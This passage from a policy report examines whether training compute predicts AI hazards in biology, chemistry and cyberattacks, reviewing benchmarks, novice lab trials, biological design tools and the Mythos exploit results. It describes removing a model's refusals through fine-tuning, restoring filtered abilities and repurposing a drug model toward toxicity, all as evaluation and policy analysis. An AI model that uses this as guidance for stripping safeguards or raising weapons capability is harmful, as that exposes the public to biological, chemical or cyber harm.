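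Her conclusion depends on how many of the seven steps the model helps with. Assuming the steps are independent and each has a 50% chance of success, a model that raised that chance to 70% at only one step would increase the chance of completing all seven from 0.8% to 1.1%. The same improvement at every step would increase it to about 8%, or tenfold. Small gains across a whole project could help an attacker more than a large gain in planning, and a test of planning knowledge would miss them.

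### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge. It consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, written by experts, on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. A public test can't contain real weapons information, so the questions are a proxy. They cover material that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it.

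The most direct evidence that this knowledge rises with compute comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined which safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. The paper gave 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted combination of results on twelve ordinary benchmarks that best separated the models. It also had estimates of training compute for 21 of them. It calculated rank correlations, which are 100% when two measures put the models in the same order and −100% when one order is the reverse of the other.

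| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |

The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, and a model that knows more hazardous material counts as less safe. Models with more training compute therefore nearly always knew more of the biology. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

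These results cover chat models from early 2024 and before. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 140 times as many, and larger models, not counting differences in training text. As with general capability, a close fit over so wide a range doesn't show that compute can rank models within the tenfold range between the European and American thresholds.

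Models could also raise their scores on the test by exploiting patterns in the answer choices. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing. If stronger models are better at spotting such patterns, some of the correlation reflects skill at taking tests.

### The Virology Capabilities Test and current scores

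SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to approximate the troubleshooting that laboratory workers do. The questions concern practical problems with experiments and leave out explicitly hazardous material. In the recommended format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements, which allow 16 possible selections, and about 0.1% of the time with ten, which allow 1,024. This all-or-nothing marking can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

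About three dozen leading experts who took portions of the test averaged 22%, and Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%. Open-weight models' scores are not much lower. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others on four SecureBio tests, including the text-only part of the virology test. On three of the tests, the expert reference score is higher than the average or median expert's, according to SecureBio.

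| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Beam | Beam's place among 13 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 8th | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 8th | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | joint 3rd | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | 1st | Beam, 61% |

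The human pathogen test covers laboratory work with organisms that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Beam ranked first on this test but in the lower half on both molecular biology and advanced biological problem-solving. A ranking by general biological knowledge would have placed Beam below seven models that it beat on human pathogens, the subject most closely related to biological weapons.

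Newer models didn't reliably score higher either. On the virology test, Kimi K3 scored the same 50.5% as the earlier Kimi K2.6, and GLM-5.2 had the top score while its successor, GLM-5.3, scored below 52%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than DeepSeek's lighter Flash models on virology, but lower than the newer Flash model, V4.1 Flash, on the pathogen test. Some of these reversals are probably noise, because with around 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points. Comparisons are somewhat more precise when the models answer the same questions.

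All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, scoring between 48.3% and 61%. One of them was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If expert-level answers to these questions made a model hazardous, a compute threshold would have to be lower than the training compute of every model in the comparison. Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a third of the European threshold, by the 6ND formula counting active parameters. That figure excludes later stages, including four weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on 10,500 chips, which could add a great deal.

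But a model that gives expert-level answers may not be hazardous. Reflection AI itself cautions that the virology test doesn't measure whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory with the model's help.

### Trials with novices

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models often did better alone than the novices did with them. On the virology test, the assisted novices scored 28%, above the experts' average but only about half of what the latest models score alone.

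*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory on whether language models help novices do biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

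The five tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus common in gene therapy research. Four people in the group with models (5.2%) finished all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant.

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial. They found an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a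 reduction in success, but makes more than a 2.6-fold increase unlikely. Completion was also higher in the group with models at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

The result for the core tasks is only weak evidence of no effect, because very few participants completed them. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

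Whether later models would help novices more depends on why these novices failed. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques performed, and a more knowledgeable chatbot wouldn't necessarily fix that. But the models also often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials in the DNA assembly task. SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. More accurate models would remove that obstacle.

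So there is some reason to expect more uplift from 2026 models than from those of mid-2025, though the trial can't show how much. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case, since people are getting better at using models and developers are connecting models to specialised tools. But the trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

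The trial provides almost no evidence on whether models with more training compute gave more help. It compared having access to models with having no access, and participants with access could switch freely between models, including GPT-4.5, which had a very large pretraining run, and the smaller o4-mini.

### What developers have concluded

Developers have to classify their models without waiting for trials like this. OpenAI's "High" level for biology applies to models that give novices enough help to create known biological threats. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a chatbot version that carries out tasks with tools, as High in its biological and chemical category. Two months earlier, Anthropic had applied its stricter Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Both companies, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, acted as a precaution. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" significant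 help to people with basic scientific training, not that it had measured such help.

Neither definition mentions compute. OpenAI had judged its o3 model to be below High earlier the same year. It doesn't publish training compute for these systems, so outsiders can't check whether the change in category coincided with a larger training run.

Different companies' risk classifications also can't be treated as a single scale and compared with compute, because the companies use different standards. Reflection AI rates Beam as "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons, a rating based on comparison with other open-weight models and on whether the release materially changes the threats. A model can therefore outperform all its rivals on pathogen knowledge and still count as Limited if they are close behind. OpenAI's High is an absolute standard. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight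 LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that under relative standards, a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach a high level of risk without any single release looking like a large step.

The evidence on chemical weapons is much more limited. OpenAI assesses biological and chemical risk as one category, but its gpt-oss study relied mainly on biology tests, and the novice trials included no chemical weapons tasks. Apart from the WMDP correlations, little evidence here shows how chemical risk changes with compute.

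### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues work at OpenAI, and their study was part of the company's decision to release gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so testing only the released version would not have shown what an attacker might retrain it to do. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on chips, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

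The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests. They then used reinforcement learning to make it better at biology, giving it a web browser and questions from several specialist collections. They also had another model insert errors into published laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, because it trailed human experts most at this task.

Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and led by only one point on the other. It was also still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. On SecureBio's tests it was about level with o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach High.

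This gives some support to thresholds. If a skilled and well-funded team can't push a model far beyond what it could do at release, then facts fixed before release, such as its training compute, are more likely to remain informative. The support is limited because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement than in a model with less of this training. OpenAI was also judging a model that it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues don't expect the reassurance to last, because they think even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

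### Taking the biology out

The cleanest way to test whether compute determines a model's hazardous knowledge is to train models with the same compute on different data, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, which takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model by the 6ND formula. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about hazardous biology.

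The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small language model, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. To keep the amount of training equal, the models given filtered data were trained on a little of the remaining text more than once.

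O'Brien and colleagues removed the WMDP questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, with no noticeable loss of general knowledge. A compute threshold could not separate them from the unfiltered model, which had the hazardous knowledge but used the same compute and had nearly the same general ability.

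The experiment used small models, far below any general threshold in law, and tested knowledge instead of uplift. It shows directly how a false positive could arise, since a developer could filter a very large model's training data in the same way. It is weaker evidence about false negatives. Further training on about 300 million tokens of specialist text did not easily restore the missing biology to the filtered models. That was less than a thousandth of the original training text, so for these models at least, a trivial amount of extra compute wasn't enough to recover the knowledge.

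Merely reducing the amount of biology in the training data may leave a model about as skilled in biology as its general ability would predict. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining gpt-oss, but did not do this for o4-mini, a model with similar general ability. After Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, the two performed about equally on biology. This need not contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove the subject altogether, because halving a large collection still leaves at least one account of most facts in it. The OpenAI tests also reward reasoning about experiments, which a model can learn partly from other subjects.

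Even thorough filtering of training data does not stop a model from using information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions well when given a relevant passage, so a model with a search tool could look up much of what it had never learned. They reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which would limit the uplift. This argument is persuasive for single facts but less so for troubleshooting, where a novice may find every relevant page and still not know which one explains the failed experiment.

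## Small specialised models in biology and chemistry

Developers train specialised biological models on DNA, proteins or similar data instead of ordinary text. These models predict how a molecule will behave or propose a new one, whereas the chatbots in those studies explain biology to people. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy. Compute thresholds do not suit specialised models well, because training even the largest takes a small fraction of the compute used to train a leading chatbot.

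### What goes in and what comes out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the twenty standard amino acids. They write DNA in the same way with four letters. A protein language model learns from millions of protein strings much as a chatbot learns from text. It is trained to fill in hidden letters or predict the next one by giving a probability to every possible letter. Evolution tends to remove changes that break a protein, so a letter with a very low probability would often damage the protein.

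This gives researchers a way to judge mutations. Suppose the usual amino acid at some position is a, and a mutation replaces it with b:

score = ln(P(b | rest of the sequence) / P(a | rest of the sequence))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the original amino acid and 0.003 to its replacement, the score is ln(0.003/0.6), or about −5.3, which suggests that the mutation harms the protein. A geneticist could use such scores to decide which of a patient's inherited mutations to investigate first.

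Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. With a protein design model, the user specifies a target and the model proposes a protein that should bind to it. Some chemistry models instead propose small molecules, the class that includes most drugs, that should bind to a target.

Most of these models can't explain an answer or help with a failed experiment. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, users often have to choose the right tool, run it from a command line, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output themselves. A beginner would probably get stuck early. For this reason, as Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, biosecurity researchers initially separated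 two risks: chatbots would "raise the floor" by helping novices, and biological models would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts.

### Why size is a poor guide to the hazard

Two protein models with the same number of parameters and training tokens take about the same compute to train, even if one learns from plant enzymes and the other from viral proteins. Only the second is likely to be much use for work on viruses. The model's purpose matters too. Tools that predict how transmissible or drug-resistant a virus is from its sequence bear more directly on biosecurity than a much larger model that designs industrial enzymes.

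Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Epoch AI could estimate training compute for only a small subset, and the estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that the availability and quality of data seem to limit progress more than compute does, and that compute might matter even less for abilities related to misuse.

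Compute still matters among models of the same kind. Protein language models have improved greatly with scale, and xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese model with 100 billion parameters, outperforms Meta's smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks. Comparisons between different kinds of model are less informative. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised protein models such as AlphaFold, but the two groups have different designs and do different jobs.

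Developers also adapt models to new purposes. Google DeepMind turned AlphaFold 2 into AlphaMissense, which predicts whether changing a single amino acid in a human protein will disrupt its function. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database began as another developer's model, and 58 of them build on Meta's ESM-2 family. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that adapting a model to a new purpose may hardly change its total training compute.

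In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, Urbina and colleagues modified a small model that they used for drug discovery. The model normally penalised molecules that it predicted to be toxic. They changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead, and it proposed candidate toxic molecules. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists this kind of repurposing among the ways AI could help someone design chemical weapons.

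Urbina and colleagues did not synthesise the molecules. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and a generated molecule may be unstable or impractical to make. Attackers could also start from poisons that chemists already know, so a list of new candidates may not help them much. But the study does show that a small change of purpose can turn a useful model into a worrying one without a larger training run, so no compute threshold could separate the two versions.

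### The threshold of 10^23 FLOP

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) made some allowance for small specialised models by setting a threshold for those trained on "primarily biological sequence data" that was a thousand times lower than the general one. Developers of models above it would have had to report on their security, testing for dangerous uses and other precautions.

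The order does not explain why the figure is 10^23, but the concern behind it is probably misuse. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a commentary from a Georgetown University research centre, says that people could exploit biological design tools to create new pathogens or toxins, or to evade screening. A separate threshold makes sense if a given amount of compute is more dangerous when developers use it to train on biological sequences than on ordinary text. That assumption is reasonable, but it means that regulators cannot rely on compute alone, because they have to look at the training data to know which threshold applies.

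Soon after the order, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* checked which models the lower threshold would catch. Its dataset held nearly a hundred biological sequence models, and it plotted training compute for 46 systems. It singled out xTrimoPGLM-100B, which its developers trained on about a trillion protein tokens:

6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.0 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

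That is six times the threshold. More than a dozen other models came within a factor of ten of it. The training compute of biological models had also been growing eight- to tenfold a year, and at that rate many of their successors would have crossed the threshold within about a year. But Villalobos and Atanasov examined a larger set of more than 360 models in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* and found that training compute grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and much more slowly afterwards.

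Some later models were larger. The larger version of Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter. The usual formula puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22 times the biological threshold and 22% of the European threshold of 10^25. ESM3, a model that predicts and designs proteins, is probably near the top of Epoch AI's range, at around 10^24 FLOP. A rule that used only the European threshold would miss both models.

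The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after the 10^23 threshold had lapsed with the rest of the order.

Even while it was in force, the threshold could miss models trained on large amounts of biological data if most of their training data was of other kinds. Meta trained Galactica-120B, a language model, with more than 10^23 FLOP, mainly on scientific text but also on protein and DNA databases. Because biological data made up a minority of the training material, the model probably fell outside the rule. Epoch AI points out that a much larger model could too. A training run of 10^25 FLOP typically uses around ten trillion tokens, while public databases hold about seven billion protein sequences, or roughly two trillion tokens if the sequences average 300 letters. If a developer included all of them, they would still make up only about a fifth of the training data, and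 the developer would not have had to report the model unless its training compute reached 10^26 FLOP.

The wording also left out most of chemistry. The drug-discovery model in the 2022 study was trained on small drug-like molecules rather than biological sequences, so the lower threshold would not have covered it at any size.

Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve the problem. To cover every worrying tool, it might have to be near the bottom of the range in Epoch AI's database, where it would also cover a large share of ordinary academic biology. Universities build most of the models in the database, and many of those models have no obvious connection to weapons.

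### Rating the tools directly

RAND Europe, a branch of the RAND research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, tried another approach in September 2025. Their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools rates tools by what they can do and how easily people can get them. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, small-molecule design and the prediction of pathogens' properties, and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. They gave each of the 57 one grade for capabilities relevant to misuse and another for maturity and availability, then combined the two into an overall rating.

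| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red (action recommended) | 13 | 23% |
| Amber (consider action) | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The counts for the top two ratings come from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes a planned successor that will update the ratings continuously. Several of the Red tools have functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

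Of the 13 Red tools, 8 (61.5%) are fully open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Across all 57 tools, 82.5% had at least one open component, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article. The 61.5% figure needs careful interpretation because availability counts towards the rating, so a tool that anyone can download is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable one that its developer keeps private.

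For the same reason, training compute could never match these ratings exactly. Publishing a private model makes it more available, which can raise its rating, but does not change its training compute. Compute might still track the grade for capability, but nobody outside the project can check, because the index does not disclose which 57 tools it assessed, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*.

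The indirect evidence suggests that training compute is only weakly related to capability in these models. Zakaria says that teams can build many of these tools with modest compute and open datasets, and that the tools often escape hardware controls. Epoch AI also holds that data matter more than compute, but both are judgements about the field as a whole. A proper test would compare the capability grades with training compute within each category, since a protein designer and an immune-system model may need very different amounts of compute to be equally advanced.

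A tool that falls below a compute threshold is unlikely to face much other scrutiny. In Epoch AI's database, 95% of frontier language models have documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Only about 3% of all the models have a documented risk assessment or test for risky abilities before release.

### Leaving dangerous sequences out

Evo 2 is one of the exceptions. Its developers left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data, and ESM3's developers did the same for its open-weight version. Like filtering text for chatbots, this can reduce the hazard while barely changing the training compute.

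It is less certain that the protection will last. The weights of Evo 2 are public, so its developers can't control what other people train it on. Epoch AI warns that further training on suitable data can restore an ability that developers tried to leave out of an open-weight model. The Frontier Model Forum says only that such abilities may be "partially recoverable". Righetti and colleagues add that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying biological models or building new ones.

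This finding is less reassuring than that of *Deep Ignorance*, which found that a modest amount of further training did not easily restore the missing biology to filtered language models. The two findings don't contradict each other, because general knowledge of biology learned from text is different from the patterns in a family of sequences. But the result for language models shouldn't be applied to DNA models without testing.

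If data are the scarce input, governments might do better to control the data. A roadmap from RAND takes this approach. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes a RAND researcher proposing tiers of access, so that only legitimate scientists can use the datasets most relevant to misuse. But biology depends on open data, and restrictions could also slow research into cures.

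### Who could operate the tools

Getting a dangerous design out of one of these models takes expertise, and making and using it takes a laboratory, materials and practised skill. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a sceptical 2024 review of the published research, found much of that research speculative or weak in its methods. It concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk.

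Language-model agents have since weakened one part of that objection, because an agent might choose and operate a biological tool for someone who couldn't. Lee, Worland and colleagues tested whether seven leading language models, some closed and some open-weight, could do this in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026).

In one part of the study, the agents had to name a suitable tool for a given function, such as designing a protein. Many scored about 80%, but accuracy fell when they had to infer the function from a realistic research scenario. In the other part, the agents had to operate ESM3 and a tool that predicts which mutations help a virus evade immunity, both on simplified tasks. The agents could run both tools, but most could not do so every time. When they failed, it was often because they mishandled data or made mistakes in working autonomously.

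Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail the user supplied, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks but not consistently, so an expert can't assume that expertise will get better work out of an agent. The closed models often refused tasks involving viral proteins, or a content filter blocked the requests. These refusals and blocks limit what the study can show about the models' underlying ability, but they are also an obstacle to misuse.

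*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on computational biology tasks that previously required experienced biologists. The human experts used for comparison had doctorates in biology, at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two years of coding. According to SecureBio's summary, *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, frontier models consistently matched or beat the experts on well-documented technical procedures. They were less consistent on tasks that needed biological creativity, and they could not carry out the whole process from start to finish.

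Agents have made the computer work easier, but the laboratory work still has to be done. Neither study tested whether a novice could use an agent's output to make anything, and the large laboratory trial with mid-2025 chatbots suggests that most novices would still fail at this step. Experts with a laboratory, however, could save time immediately by using an agent to handle unfamiliar software. NTI's *The AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that coding agents have already opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers.

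An agent and a biological tool can also do things together that neither can do alone, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that testing them separately may miss this. Counting their training compute separately has the same weakness. A threshold for general models might catch an agent trained with enough compute, but someone could pair a small protein-design model with a general model trained with less compute, such as Kimi K2, and both would be below the European threshold.

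## Training scale and the ability to carry out cyberattacks

A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory, and a model can write the code that carries it out. Testing whether a model can attack a simulated computer network therefore comes much closer to measuring the real danger than asking it questions about viruses does for biological weapons.

An attacker usually has to do three kinds of work. The first is finding a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an outsider could abuse. The second is writing an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the software do something its makers never intended. The third is the long process of moving from machine to machine across a network, which is unnecessary only if the first machine holds everything the attacker wants. A model can be good at finding flaws but very bad at exploiting them, so each ability may depend on training compute to a different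 degree.

Since Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the training compute of their strongest models, outsiders have to compare small models with large ones, or open-weight models with closed ones, and judge how much of the difference in ability comes from compute.

### Claims about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave access to companies in Project Glasswing, which used the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos to hack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a forum essay by a former penetration tester, quotes the company as writing that the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If so, training a model to program better also makes it better at hacking, which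 supports the premise that hazardous capability comes with general capability.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also linked Mythos to compute. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he called the model "right about on trend" for its size and the computing power used to train it. If he is right, a regulator who knew how much compute Anthropic was using could have anticipated Mythos. But he gave no figures, and nobody outside Anthropic has the numbers to check his claim.

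### Finding flaws

The evidence most often cited against the idea that hacking skill increases with scale comes from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took two flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos, one in the FreeBSD operating system and one in OpenBSD. He extracted the relevant code for each and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, in a single request without tools.

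All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. Understanding the OpenBSD flaw takes careful reasoning about arithmetic, and only gpt-oss-120b explained it completely. Fort also gave more than 25 models a short piece of code that looks dangerous but is harmless. Several small models correctly judged it harmless, while many larger and more expensive ones did not.

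After Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b also reported a flaw in the fixed version of the FreeBSD code. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code. The table gives the results for four models whose sizes he lists.

| Model | Active parameters | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw | Fixed code judged safe | Harmless code |
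|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | Found | Missed | 0 of 3 runs | Correct |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | Found | Fully explained | 3 of 3 runs | Wrong |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | Found | Missed | 2 of 3 runs | Correct |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | Found | Missed | 0 of 3 runs | Correct |

The false alarms make the perfect score on FreeBSD much less impressive, because a model that called all code vulnerable would have got the same score. Suppose that one function in a thousand has a flaw, and that a model catches every flaw but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions. For every thousand functions, it would flag about 667, and only one of those would have a flaw. Ordinary code is probably easier to recognize as sound than code that had a flaw until recently, so the real ratio should be better, but someone would still have to sort through the reports.

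Fort concludes that cyber ability is "jagged", meaning that the ranking of models changes from task to task and ability doesn't rise smoothly with model size. The table supports this for models from different developers. DeepSeek R1 has ten times as many active parameters as gpt-oss-20b, but the two have identical results on all four tests.

The two gpt-oss models allow a fairer comparison of the effect of training compute, since OpenAI released them on the same day. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that the larger model took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model did better on the OpenBSD flaw and on the fixed code, but worse on the harmless code. These results come from one pair of models and a handful of runs, but they hint that compute helps with the harder judgements, even if it doesn't help with the easy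 ones.

### The needle and the haystack

Critics replied that Fort had done the hardest part of the work for the models. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one reader compared searching a whole program to finding a needle in a haystack, and Fort's test to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort's OpenBSD prompt also suggested what kind of error to consider, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos an entire program, told it in effect to find a vulnerability, and let it experiment.

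*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* describes a test somewhere between the two, run by Semgrep, another security company. Semgrep gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a set of tools and the whole file that contained each flaw, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw in any trial, and they still mostly failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. Since these were large commercial models, the result suggests that Mythos really was better at searching, and that wording and hints can greatly change the outcome.

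Fort had said from the start that his test did not cover searching a whole codebase. He argues that software built around a model can narrow the search first, then give the model small pieces of code. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw this way with cheap models, though it did not claim to have done the same for the OpenBSD flaw. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort distinguished his "toy experiments with tiny models" from AISLE's record on real software. AISLE also reports finding three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the surrounding system matters more than the model. It also uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show that small models would be enough.

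Results from Project Glasswing are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the project, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities if companies had spent as much on running them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms, but it accounted for 271 of the 423 security fixes in the Firefox browser in April.

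Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos stands out more for raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. This fits Fort's results on the fixed code rather well. Nearly any model can flag suspicious code as broken, but ruling out a flaw seems to be harder. Mythos does this well partly because it can often build an exploit to check whether a flaw is real.

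### Building exploits

The models differ much more clearly in their ability to develop exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into an index built like its general capability index. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

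This may be consistent with Ball's claim that Mythos was on trend, because Epoch AI measures the trend over time, while Ball measures it against size and compute. If Anthropic trained Mythos with unusually large amounts of compute for its date, the model could be ahead of Epoch AI's trend and still on Ball's. If Anthropic used an ordinary amount, Ball is wrong. The index contains no compute figures, so it can't be used to determine which is true.

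*ExploitBench*, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far AI models get in exploiting 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a description of each flaw and earns credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can make the target run any code they choose. Mythos reached that stage on 16 to 18 of the flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5.

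The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the same test on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not reach the top on any of the 41 flaws, while the most cyber-capable models did so on an average of 20. The gap looks smaller with partial credit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives average scores of 76.2% for the leading American models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader.

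Kimi K3 failed on all 41 flaws, but it could still succeed occasionally on flaws of this kind. If its true success rate were 7%, it would fail on all 41 about one time in twenty. Even that rate is far below the leading models' rate of almost half.

Fort's test has little bearing on this, because he asked small models to describe how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, not to build a working exploit. Their descriptions were often good. Fort himself suggests that the dividing line may fall between reasoning about an exploit and inventing a new way to deliver one when the obvious way fails.

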